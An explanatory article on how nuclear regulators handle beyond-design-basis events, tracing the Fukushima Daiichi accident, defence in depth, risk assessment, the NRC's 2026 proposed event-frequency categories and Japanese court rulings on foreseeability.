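# Beyond-design-basis events: how nuclear regulators prepared for unidentified hazards after Fukushima, and whether AI can follow

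## How reactors are designed against listed accidents, and what happened at Fukushima

A beyond-design-basis event at a nuclear power plant is more severe than, or different from, the events that designers had to show the plant's safety equipment could withstand. The best-known case is the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which began on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that hit the plant was far higher than its design allowed for. It cut off the plant's electricity, the fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Regulators elsewhere then re-examined the hazards on their own lists, and many also called for extra ways to cool the fuel regardless of what had gone wrong. Developers of the most advanced AI systems also build safeguards against lists of known risks, so they may be able to learn from the nuclear experience.

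Reactor safety is mostly a problem of heat, and in particular of the heat that a reactor goes on producing after it has stopped.

### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can stop that reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains, they give off heat as they decay, even after the chain reaction stops. In the first second or so after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of the power at which the reactor was running. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at about 2 percent after an hour and 1 percent after a day, and it declines much more slowly after that.

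One percent of a reactor's full power is still a lot of heat. A reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts of heat produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown and 10 megawatts a day later. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.3 megajoules at atmospheric pressure, so even after a day this reactor can boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces that water or removes the heat another way, the water level falls below the top of the fuel. The metal cladding around the fuel then overheats and reacts with the steam to make hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

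A plant finally discharges the heat to the sea, a river, a lake or the atmosphere, which is called the ultimate heat sink. Moving the heat there normally takes electricity. The large pumps run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or emergency diesel generators, while the valves and instruments run on direct current (DC) from batteries. All the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi needed DC power for control, and many also needed AC power, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards.

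A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency AC supply. Fukushima Daiichi had equipment to cool its reactors in a blackout. Unit 1, the oldest reactor, had an isolation condenser. Steam rose from the reactor, condensed in tubes running through a tank of water, and ran back down by gravity, while the water in the tank boiled off into the air. The tank held enough water for eight hours. In the later units, steam from the reactor spun a small turbine that drove a water pump, and this system was designed to run for at least four hours. Neither system needed AC power to move water, but without batteries an operator cannot work the valves from the control room or read how much water is left in the reactor.

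The pressure inside a hot reactor of this type is about 70 bar, and the low-pressure pumps at Fukushima could push water in only below about 8 bar. Before a fire engine could inject water, operators had to release the pressure through relief valves, and opening those required battery power and compressed air.

### The list and the layers behind it

Whatever starts an accident, the operators have to control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011), by the Japanese government's investigation committee, lists these safety functions as "shut down, cool, contain". At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators lost control of the chain reaction, and the reactor had no containment vessel. Three Mile Island in the United States lost cooling in 1979 but its containment held, while Fukushima Daiichi lost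 both cooling and containment.

No one can test a design against everything that might threaten these functions, so designers work from a list. Each entry begins with an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident, such as a pipe break or the loss of grid power. The IAEA's safety and security glossary (2022) defines the design basis as the conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account and that the plant must withstand without exceeding authorised limits.

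An imaginary plant stands on a coast where the highest recorded flood reached 4 metres. Its designers add a metre and adopt 5 metres as the design flood. They then assume this flood happens, however rare it is, and calculate whether the plant could keep its fuel cool. The calculation is conservative, meaning that they use pessimistic values wherever they are uncertain. For example, they might assume that one of the two diesel generators fails to start and that the decay heat is at the top of its plausible range. The plant passes if the fuel still stays cool.

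The plant has passed the analysis for a 5-metre flood. The pessimistic assumptions in that analysis cover only how the plant responds to the listed flood, so they don't show what would happen at 7 metres. The 5-metre figure comes from a separate judgement about the sea, which can leave a large or small margin. According to the IAEA, engineers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly took the largest earthquake on record in a region, increased it, and assumed that it would strike at the closest point to the site. For Fukushima Daiichi's first two units, the designers relied mainly on the regional record and left out the increase.

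Designers do not trust any single protection, and arrange several in layers. This is defence in depth, and the usual scheme has five levels, shown here with the imaginary plant's equipment:

1. Preventing faults: sound construction, a 5-metre sea wall and a reliable grid connection.
2. Catching deviations early: instruments that detect a failing supply, and automatic controls that correct it or shut the reactor down.
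3. Controlling the accidents in the design basis: the diesel generators and the emergency cooling pumps.
4. Limiting a severe accident once the third level has failed: protecting the containment, and getting water to the fuel by any means to hand.
5. Reducing the harm from a release: sheltering and evacuation.

The scheme depends on protections failing independently. If two diesel generators each fail once in a hundred attempts, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in ten thousand. That calculation doesn't hold for a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections that designers had counted as separate. A flood, for example, can disable two generators in the same basement. The standard remedy is diversity, which means doing the same job with different kinds of equipment, so that whatever stops one is less likely to stop the other.

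### Calculating the risk

Probabilistic risk assessment, which the IAEA calls probabilistic safety assessment, estimates the frequency of core damage. Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event on a list. The tree branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, and each path ends in either a safe plant or a damaged core. For each system, analysts also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to pumps, valves, breakers and human errors for which failure rates exist. They multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along each path to get the frequency of that sequence, then add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage.

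Invented figures for the imaginary plant show how much the estimated risk depends on which hazards are listed. Suppose the plant loses the grid once in ten years, and each diesel fails to start one time in a hundred. A station blackout then happens once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that a flood above 5 metres happens once in 1,000 years and disables the grid connection and both diesels together. Blackouts then happen about once every 1,000 years, roughly a hundred times as often. Analysts who leave the flood out of the tree will still report 100,000 years, and checking their arithmetic won't reveal the omission.

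The assessments for Fukushima Daiichi had this kind of gap. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), began making them in the early 1990s. They relied on optimistic assumptions about what operators could do in an emergency. The IAEA found that they also covered only one reactor at a time, as was normal then, and left out any long loss of electrical power and common-cause failures from flooding. Yet in 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 had leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room housing the reactor's emergency power system.

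### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-eastern coast. Units 1, 2 and 3 of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running, and the other three were shut down for inspection and maintenance. Control rods went in automatically and stopped the chain reactions. The shaking damaged switchyard equipment and power lines, cutting the site off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should. Unit 1's isolation condenser started automatically, and operators started the steam-driven pumps at Units 2 and 3.

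So far the design had worked, even though the ground had shaken harder than the plant was designed for. The investigation committee lists a peak acceleration of 550 gal (centimetres per second squared) at the base of Unit 2, compared with 438 for the design earthquake. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking notably damaged safety equipment, and credits Japanese engineers' conservative earthquake design.

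The plant's design was far less conservative about flooding. The original design flood was 3.1 metres above sea level, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The sea walls could stop a tsunami of 5.5 metres, and they held back the first wave, which arrived at about 15:27. The second arrived at about 15:35 with a run-up (the height of the water at its furthest point inland) of 14 to 15 metres, close to a figure that TEPCO had calculated beforehand but not acted on. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the local harbour datum, and the water around them was mostly between 1.5 and 5.5 metres deep. The seawater cooling pumps stood in the open, 4 metres above the datum.

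Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, kept running. Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout. Their batteries were meant to last eight hours in a blackout, but the water had also reached the batteries or their connections. Over the next 10 to 15 minutes, Units 1, 2 and 4 lost DC power as well. The control room for Units 1 and 2 had no readings of pressure or water level, and its staff had no procedure for this situation.

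What happened next in each reactor depended partly on luck. Just before the wave, operators at Unit 1 had correctly closed a valve to stop the isolation condenser, which was cooling the reactor too fast. When the control power failed, other valves on the same pipes also closed, a fail-safe design meant to seal the reactor off. The condenser never worked again, and about two and a half hours passed before a few indicator lamps came back on and showed valves closed. Unit 2's steam-driven pump had similar fail-safe logic, but the investigation committee concluded that its valves lost their driving power before the logic could act, so they stayed open. The pump ran for about 68 hours with no batteries and nobody controlling it, although its design figure was four hours.

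Unit 3 still had battery power, and its operators made it last about two days by switching off nonessential equipment. One steam-driven pump ran until 11:36 on 12 March. The water level in the reactor then fell for about an hour, and at 12:35 the low level automatically started a second steam-driven pump, designed to refill the reactor quickly after a leak. Early on 13 March the operators feared that this pump would break and leak radioactive steam outside the containment. They stopped it, planning to switch to a low-pressure fire pump, but then could not open the relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure. The pressure rose too high for the fire pump to inject water. Workers collected car batteries to power the valves, and fire engines were injecting water by 09:25, but this was too late to save the core.

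The IAEA gives these estimates, in hours after the tsunami:

| Reactor | Cooling stopped | Core damage began | Radioactive releases began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | at once | 4–5 | about 12 |
| Unit 2 | about 68 | about 76 | about 89 |
| Unit 3 | about 35 | about 43 | about 47 |

After losing cooling, Unit 1 took roughly half as long as Units 2 and 3 to suffer fuel damage. The reactors differed in design, but Unit 1 would also be expected to overheat faster because decay heat falls after shutdown. Unit 1 lost cooling within an hour of shutdown, and the others lost it a day or more later.

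The first truck carrying a mobile power supply reached the site around 22:00 on the first evening, and 23 were there by the middle of the next morning. Crews had a power cable and a seawater hose ready for Unit 1 at about 15:30 on 12 March. At 15:36, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded in the reactor building and wrecked the cable and hose. On 14 March, another explosion destroyed the top of Unit 3's building and the hoses feeding seawater to the reactors. It also left a valve shut on the line meant for venting Unit 2's containment. On 15 March, Unit 4's building exploded, although its reactor had no fuel in it, because hydrogen had come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation ducts.

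Units 1 and 2 got grid power back on 20 March, nine days after losing it. Units 3 and 4 waited until 26 March.

### How one flood got through the layers

Fukushima Daiichi had backup diesel generators of more than one design. Most depended on seawater for cooling, so losing the shoreline pumps was enough to disable them. Three were air-cooled, a difference that should keep a single cause from disabling every generator. At Units 2 and 4, the air-cooled engines appear to have escaped the water, but the switchgear that carried their electricity was in a basement that flooded. TEPCO's 2012 summary attributes the plant's loss of AC power to flooded power panels as well as stopped diesels.

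Sharing between reactors failed in a similar way. TEPCO had connected the reactors in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6) with cables so that each could borrow power from its neighbour. The cables were a sensible precaution against a broken diesel, but in a flood they could help only if the neighbour was dry, and Units 1 to 4 all flooded. Sharing worked for Units 5 and 6 because of where one generator stood. Unit 6's surviving generator was air-cooled too, but it and its electrical gear were higher up, in a separate building. By the evening of 13 March it was powering a cooling pump at Unit 5. Both reactors came through undamaged, helped by the low decay heat of their fuel after months of shutdown.

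The IAEA concluded that the flood struck the first three of the five levels at the same time. The fourth level, which is meant to handle failure of the third, should have taken over. But in planning for severe accidents, TEPCO had assumed that AC power would soon return, that DC power and compressed air would always be available, and that only one reactor would be in trouble, with help arriving over passable roads. The fourth level therefore relied on equipment that the flood had already disabled. The operators did get hoses to the reactors, and the IAEA judged that such improvised water supplies could still have cooled the fuel if the crews had had working instruments and a simple way to release the pressure.

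The list of accidents that Fukushima Daiichi was designed to withstand included a tsunami, but one only about a fifth as high as the tsunami that hit the plant, and nearly every layer of protection against it failed. If underestimating a familiar hazard could cause this, a plant designed the same way had no evident protection against a hazard that nobody had listed.

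## What counts as beyond the design basis

An event is beyond the design basis if designers did not have to show that the safety equipment could withstand it. Engineers may have studied such an event for decades, estimated how often it will happen and installed equipment to deal with it. The category also includes hazards that nobody has thought of, because designers could not have been required to plan for them.

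The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has much stricter requirements for events within the design basis than for those beyond it. For design basis events, designers must make pessimistic assumptions and rely on "safety-related" equipment, which must meet special manufacturing and testing standards. For events beyond the design basis, the NRC often accepts ordinary equipment and more realistic assumptions, and it has no requirements for many of these events.

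US regulations have never defined a beyond-design-basis event. Mike Franovich, the incoming head of the NRC's research office, pointed this out in July 2026 to the expert committee that advises the agency on safety, according to the meeting transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). NRC staff explained at the same meeting that the usual list of design basis events came from judgement and from experience with large light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and make up the US fleet.

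A list drawn up that way doesn't sort events neatly by frequency. US designers must analyse the sudden rupture of a reactor's largest coolant pipes. According to a fracture analysis that the NRC has reviewed, such a break would happen in one common reactor type much less than once in a million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Plants lose a safety-grade electrical bus, a main distribution point for emergency power, about once in 1,000 reactor-years. NRC staff told the committee that a frequency-based list would probably bring this much more common failure into the design basis for the first time.

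### Rules added one event at a time

Two US regulations show how an event can be well known, regulated and still beyond the design basis.

The first, section 50.62 of the federal nuclear regulations, deals with failure to shut down. After a fairly routine fault, such as the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, the protection system signals the control rods to insert, but they don't go in. The reactor keeps producing far more than decay heat without enough cooling, and the pressure climbs. Engineers had argued about this kind of failure since the late 1960s. In February 1983, circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey twice failed to open automatically and release the rods, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

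The NRC issued the rule the following year. It requires equipment that is separate from the normal shutdown system and different in kind. In pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel from boiling, this equipment must stop the turbine and start a backup water supply. Some designs also need a second way to release the rods. Boiling-water reactors need another way to insert the rods, a system to inject a neutron-absorbing solution, and an automatic shutoff for the pumps that circulate water through the core. Stopping those pumps leaves more steam around the fuel, which weakens the chain reaction.

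Section 50.63, issued in 1988, covers station blackout. It requires each plant to be able to keep its fuel cool for a set time without AC power and then recover. The time depends on how many emergency power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses the grid, and how long the grid usually takes to come back. Most US plants ended up with four or eight hours.

All four factors describe the grid and the emergency generators under fairly ordinary conditions. They largely leave out a flood or earthquake that disables both, the common-cause failure that occurred at Fukushima Daiichi, where Units 1 and 2 had no grid power for nine days. The rule made plants safer against the kind of blackout it was written for, but it did not cover a much longer one.

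The NRC kept adding requirements in this way. Other rules deal with hydrogen in the containment and, since the attacks of September 2001, with the loss of large areas of a plant to explosions or fire. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, describes the blackout and shutdown rules as responses to lessons from risk studies and operating experience. That is a reasonable way to learn, but an event usually has to appear in a study or happen at a plant before anyone writes a rule for it.

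### The Task Force's first recommendation

After Fukushima, the NRC asked a group of its senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force, to review US requirements. Its report, *Recommendations for Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* (July 2011), called the existing approach a patchwork. The NRC had dealt with some beyond-design-basis events through regulations and others through orders, and had left some important measures to voluntary industry programmes. Severe accident management guidelines, for example, were voluntary, so inspectors had little basis for insisting that plants keep them up to date or train staff to use them.

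In the first of its twelve recommendations, the Task Force proposed replacing the patchwork with a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework". The framework would balance defence in depth against calculated risk and recognise beyond-design-basis requirements as a separate category. The Task Force wanted to tie it to "adequate protection", the level of safety that the NRC must require whatever the cost.

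The commissioners set this recommendation aside for separate study while the agency worked on more urgent ones. In December 2013 the staff proposed a smaller plan, which included a formal category for events just outside the design basis. The commissioners rejected that category in May 2014 and closed the recommendation, but told the staff to reconsider the idea in a longer-term project on risk management. That project ended in 2016 with the existing framework still in place.

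The NRC acted on Fukushima without settling the general question the Task Force had put first. It later wrote a broad rule on coping with beyond-design-basis events, section 50.155, but still had no general test for deciding which events belonged in that category.

### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

Regulators outside the United States had already begun to divide events beyond the design basis into categories. The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear plants, revised in 2016, use the term "design extension conditions" for accidents outside the traditional design basis that designers still consider. Designers analyze these accidents using realistic methods and must keep radioactive releases within acceptable limits.

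The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which sets common safety expectations for its members, divides design extension conditions (DEC) into two categories. In DEC A, which typically includes station blackout and failure to shut down, the plant can still prevent severe fuel damage. In DEC B, such as when a core has melted inside an intact containment, the fuel is already badly damaged and the aim is to limit the release of radioactive material.

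"Design extension condition" is a narrower term than "beyond the design basis". It covers only events that somebody has selected and designed for, while the older term also covers events that nobody has selected. The new name also makes these accidents part of the designer's job, whereas "beyond the design basis" can suggest that designers don't need to deal with them.

Some accidents would release so much radioactive material, or release it so quickly, that protective measures outside the plant would not be enough. The IAEA and WENRA expect "practical elimination" of these accidents, which means designers must show that the conditions are either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. Typical candidates are a sudden failure of the reactor vessel and a hydrogen explosion that breaks the containment. The IAEA published guidance on practical elimination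 in 2024.

In its 2013 report on new reactor designs, WENRA stated that a designer could not claim practical elimination just by meeting a general probability cut-off. Designers should still add any reasonably practicable measure that lowers the risk further. This caution was justified because a calculation that gives a very low probability can omit an important hazard, as the Fukushima assessments omitted flooding.

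### The definitions proposed in 2026

The NRC has now proposed its own definition in response to an executive order. President Trump signed the order in May 2025, telling the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC (2026) announced the resulting package on 1 July 2026, describing it as its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades.

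Under the proposal, a design basis event is an initiating event whose frequency is at or above a threshold acceptable to the NRC. A beyond-design-basis event is either an initiating event that is rarer than that threshold but still frequent enough to be credible, or an event outside the design basis that a regulation specifically requires the plant to consider.

The second route exists because blackout and failure to shut down don't fit the first very well. Each combines an initiating event with further failures. The loss of the grid that begins a blackout is easily frequent enough to be a design basis event, but a scheme that sorts plant problems by the first disturbance would miss the generator failures that follow. Naming such events in regulations keeps them from being overlooked.

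The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454, and not in the proposed rule itself, so that applicants can argue for different ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) sets out the scheme:

| Category | Frequency of initiating event, per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | 1 in 10,000 or more | Traditional conservative analysis |
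| Beyond design basis | From 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000, or named in a regulation | Realistic analysis, with checks on uncertainties, safety margins, defence in depth and cliff edges |
| Non-credible | Below 1 in a million | None, unless a regulation names the event |

Analysts must compare the thresholds with the upper 95 percent confidence bound on an event's frequency, the value they are 95 percent confident the true frequency does not exceed. The guide also has criteria that don't depend on frequency. For instance, a single wrong control input by an operator counts as a design basis event if it could put the plant into an undesirable state.

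Moving an event from the first row to the second makes it much easier to handle. Designers can assume that all equipment works unless the initiating event has disabled it, and they can rely on equipment that is not safety-related. They must still look for cliff edges, where slightly worse conditions would lead to a much worse outcome.

The NRC at first considered putting both groups into the design basis. It decided against this because its experience with blackout and failure to shut down suggested that such events did not need full design-basis treatment. The Task Force also wanted a coherent category, but its aim was to strengthen protection beyond the design basis, whereas the 2026 proposal is meant partly to remove "unnecessary conservatism" from the analysis of rarer events.

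The definitions would be mandatory for new applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule takes effect, and optional for existing plants. NRC staff expect a plant that opts in to adopt the whole scheme. Such a plant could probably drop the ejection of a control rod from its design basis, but it would have to address the loss of an electrical bus. The large pipe break would stay in the design basis because another regulation requires it.

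The rule does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. NRC slides from August 2026, which have the same title as the proposed rule, list 31 August as the end of the comment period and December as the estimated publication date of the final rule.

### Sorting three events

This example uses invented figures for three initiating events at the imaginary coastal plant. The median is the analysts' central estimate, and the true frequency is as likely to be above it as below.

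| Initiating event | Median, per reactor-year | Upper 95% bound | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feedwater tank ruptures | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,500 | Beyond design basis |
| A seawater pipe bursts and floods the electrical basement | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Design basis |
| The reactor vessel suddenly ruptures | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | Non-credible |

The burst pipe has a lower median frequency than the ruptured tank, but it gets stricter treatment because the analysts know much less about how often it happens. Thousands of similar tanks are in use elsewhere, so the analysts know fairly well how often they rupture. For the pipe, their upper bound is five times the median. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a curve commonly used in risk analysis that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 8 percent chance that the pipe's true frequency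 exceeds once in 10,000 reactor-years, which is more than the 5 percent the test allows.

This is sensible, because the less is known about a listed event, the harder it is to exclude. It also means that research can reclassify an event without any change to the plant. If pipe inspections cut the ratio between the bound and the median from five to three, the bound would fall to about 1 in 13,000 and the flood would leave the design basis.

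It is hard to show from operating records alone that an event falls below these thresholds. If an event has frequency *f* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is *e*^(−*fN*), which falls to 5 percent when *fN* is about 3. A record of *N* reactor-years without the event therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/*N* on its frequency, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that an event is rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without one, and the world's power reactors have accumulated only about 20,000. For 1 in a million, it would take 3 million. Below the upper threshold, the "data-backed" numbers therefore have to come largely from models, component failure rates or experience in other industries, and they are only as good as the assumptions used to apply those sources to the plant.

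Analysts also have to decide what counts as one event. If ten similar pipes each burst once in 50,000 reactor-years, each would fall below the design basis threshold on its own, but as a group they would burst once in 5,000 reactor-years and belong in the design basis. The NRC's draft guide includes advice on grouping so that events end up in the appropriate category.

### Objections to the scheme

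The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the approach viable in its letter of 24 July 2026 but had several reservations. One was that the categories are based only on how often an event starts, so two events with the same frequency get the same treatment even if one would shut the plant down and the other could melt the fuel. The committee suggested adding limits on consequences within each category.

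It also warned of confusion with the Licensing Modernization Project, a method that some developers of advanced reactors already use. That method uses the frequency of whole event sequences, from the first disturbance to the outcome. The definitions in Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing rules, are also written in terms of event sequences (*§ 53.020 Definitions*). At the imaginary plant, the loss of the grid comes once in ten years, but the sequence in which both diesels also fail comes once in 100,000. A method based on initiating events would put the grid loss in the design basis, while one based on sequences would put the blackout outside it, and engineers would describe both results in almost the same words. The NRC staff chose initiating events because the data are easier to find and applicants would not need a full probabilistic risk assessment.

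The cut-offs also differ. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the committee in July that the proposed thresholds were reasonable. But he noted that the Licensing Modernization Project considers sequences as rare as 1 in 2 million, and asked whether its users could now stop at 1 in a million.

Committee member Robert Martin also worried about the rules that name particular events. He asked whether the old requirement would become a formality if a risk assessment showed that failure to shut down is rarer than 1 in a million. The NRC staff answered that the proposal removes none of these requirements, though such a calculation might support a request for an exemption. These requests are already common. In 2022, the NRC let one licensee remove the separate system that section 50.62 had required for starting its backup water supply.

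Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC as too lenient, objected to the package's overall direction. He argued that public confidence depends on common standards that don't change with risk calculations or staff discretion, though he said he had not had time to review the proposal fully. His concern has some force because the thresholds are only guidance and each applicant can propose others. But the old list also relied on judgement, and it left out electrical failures that are much more common than some of the accidents it included.

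### Where an unlisted event goes

The main difficulty, which these criticisms don't address, is that the scheme can't classify an unidentified hazard. Analysts can't estimate the frequency of an event they haven't thought of, so they have no median or upper bound to compare with a threshold. The 95 percent test accounts for uncertainty about how often a listed event happens, but not for events missing from the list.

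In practice, the plant's designers would do nothing about an unlisted event, just as they would do nothing about a non-credible one. But somebody has examined the non-credible event and found reasons to think it extremely rare, whereas the unlisted one might happen every few decades. In an early draft of a guide on identifying events, the NRC called it essential to find a comprehensive set covering every source of radioactivity, every hazard and every operating state of the plant. That is the right aim, but nobody can prove that their set is complete.

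A defender of the proposal can fairly reply that the frequency categories are only one part of the regulations. The rules on blackout and failure to shut down remain, and each starts from a plant condition that several causes could produce. A plant that can survive without AC power has some protection against any cause of a blackout, including one nobody has listed, unless that cause also disables the equipment for coping with the blackout.

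Checks for cliff edges can help in a similar way. Analysts studying the burst seawater pipe might find that a little more water would reach a second switchboard. The owner might then move that switchboard upstairs, where it would be safe from basement flooding, whatever the source. But the analysts would have looked there only because the pipe was on their list.

Defence in depth depends least on the list, and the advisory committee found a weakness in how the draft guide treats it. According to the guide, a plant that complies with existing regulations inherently has adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large light-water reactors, for which the regulations were written. It was not convinced for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history, because the rules on blackout and failure to shut down came from weaknesses in the older type. It suggested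 that the NRC explain when compliance is enough and give guidance on a separate assessment for designs where it is not. Engineers have also had the least time to discover which events belong on the list for new designs.

One long-standing analysis almost entirely disregards the cause of the accident. Designers must assume that the fuel releases a substantial amount of radioactive material (into the containment, in a light-water reactor) and show that the plant's barriers would limit the dose to people outside. The NRC staff told the committee that they would keep this analysis in the design basis however rare the accidents behind it might be. The analysis still depends partly on the list, because the assumed release comes from a set of known accident sequences. An unforeseen accident that released more material or broke the containment could go beyond what the analysis covers.

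## Unidentified hazards, underestimated hazards and dismissed warnings

After an accident, people often say that nobody expected it. That can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which is true.

| What went wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody responsible for the plant had listed the hazard | A wider search, and protection that does not need the list |
| The hazard was on the list, but with too small a size or too low a frequency | Better estimates and larger margins |
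| Somebody gave a warning, and the people who could act on it set it aside | Better governance, such as firm deadlines and a regulator able to enforce them |
| Each hazard was on the list, but nobody had considered them together | Analysis of combinations, and protection that does not need the list |

A hazard is unidentified in the strict sense only if nobody has listed it. A wider search, for example through accidents in other countries and industries, will find only some of these hazards. Analysts also have to choose which combinations of hazards to study, because twenty hazards make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A plant therefore also needs protection built around a safety function, such as a way to get water to the fuel whatever has stopped the pumps. This protection would also help if a hazard had been underestimated or a warning dismissed, but somebody still has to decide to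 install it.

One accident can fit several rows of the table. The classification also depends on whose knowledge counts, since a geologist may know of a hazard that a plant's engineers have never heard of. Both complications apply to the Fukushima tsunami.

### What was known about the tsunami

TEPCO's tsunami height estimates rose several times after the original design. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) lists 5.7 metres from a re-evaluation that used the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 guide. TEPCO made some changes to the plant as a result.

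In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published an assessment indicating that a much larger wave was possible. It dealt with "tsunami earthquakes", which raise far bigger waves than their shaking would suggest. Three had been recorded along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, none of them off Fukushima. The seismologists saw no reason why the next one could not happen anywhere along the trench. A rate of about one every 133 years meant about a 20 percent chance of another somewhere along the trench within 30 years, and about a 6 percent chance on any particular stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima. The headquarters later rated its confidence in parts of this forecast as fairly low.

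In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. That July, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question before TEPCO committed to new defences. The IAEA found that further evaluations were still under way when the 2011 tsunami struck, and that TEPCO had added no protection in the meantime. The company gave the regulator its 2008 result on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

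There was also evidence from 869, when, according to a court chronicle, a great earthquake and flood struck north-eastern Japan. Geologists had found sand from that tsunami kilometres inland on the Sendai plain, north of the plant. When TEPCO applied a published model of the 869 earthquake to its own site, it calculated a wave of 8 to 9 metres, which would have stayed just below the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood but covered the seawater pumps. Yukinobu Okamura, a government geologist, raised the 869 tsunami at one of the regulator's expert meetings in 2009. TEPCO dug for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast, found some in the north but not in the south, and treated the matter as unsettled.

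The tsunami was therefore an identified hazard that the original designers underestimated, and from 2008 TEPCO had a warning that it put off acting on. The earthquake came closer to being unidentified. According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, even though earthquakes that large had struck similar parts of the world in recent decades. TEPCO's engineers had calculated about the right wave height, but they had assumed a different earthquake. That difference hardly matters to someone deciding where to put a generator, but it became important in court.

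### What the investigations found

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) directly blamed TEPCO and the regulators for what it called a "manmade" accident, and concluded that the accident's direct causes were all foreseeable. TEPCO and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator at the time, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency had also told plant owners that they did not need to consider a station blackout because the probability was small, then asked them to write the justification for this.

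The commission also accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. TEPCO cited low calculated frequencies as a reason not to build defences, but objected that the method was too uncertain when others proposed basing a safety assessment on it. That objection would also apply to TEPCO's own argument against building defences. Omoto's history gives one such frequency, a 2006 estimate that a 10-metre tsunami would come once in 100,000 years.

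The IAEA puts less weight on bad faith in its explanation. It describes a basic assumption, widely shared in Japan, that the plants were already robust enough, so organisations and their staff tended not to question the level of safety. Japan also had no rule requiring owners to reassess natural hazards periodically. On this account, several honest engineers could each have thought further study was responsible. But the commission had stronger evidence of deliberate delay. TEPCO had postponed its own deadline for the wider earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016, and the commission found that the company judged tsunami risk partly by the threat of shutdowns and lawsuits.

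Better governance might have been enough to prevent the accident, but the commission also thought it might have been prevented if Japan had adopted the measures against explosions and fires that the US introduced after the attacks of September 2001. If the commission was right, equipment bought for one hazard could have protected the plant from a very different one.

### Foreseeability in court

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade considering whether anyone should have foreseen the accident. TEPCO has to compensate victims regardless, because Japanese law holds nuclear operators liable without proof of fault. On 2 September 2026, for instance, the Osaka District Court ordered it to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The cases against the state and TEPCO's former executives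 are harder.

The Supreme Court cleared the state in June 2022, by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 assessment, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for the calculated wave. The real tsunami was larger and came from a wider range of directions, so the accident might well have happened anyway. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought the government should also have required watertight buildings, which could have prevented the accident. The Osaka court followed the majority in 2026.

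A month after the Supreme Court's decision, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen in a suit brought by its shareholders. The court found that they could have made important rooms watertight in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). Parts of Fukushima Daiichi and some other Japanese plants already had such protection.

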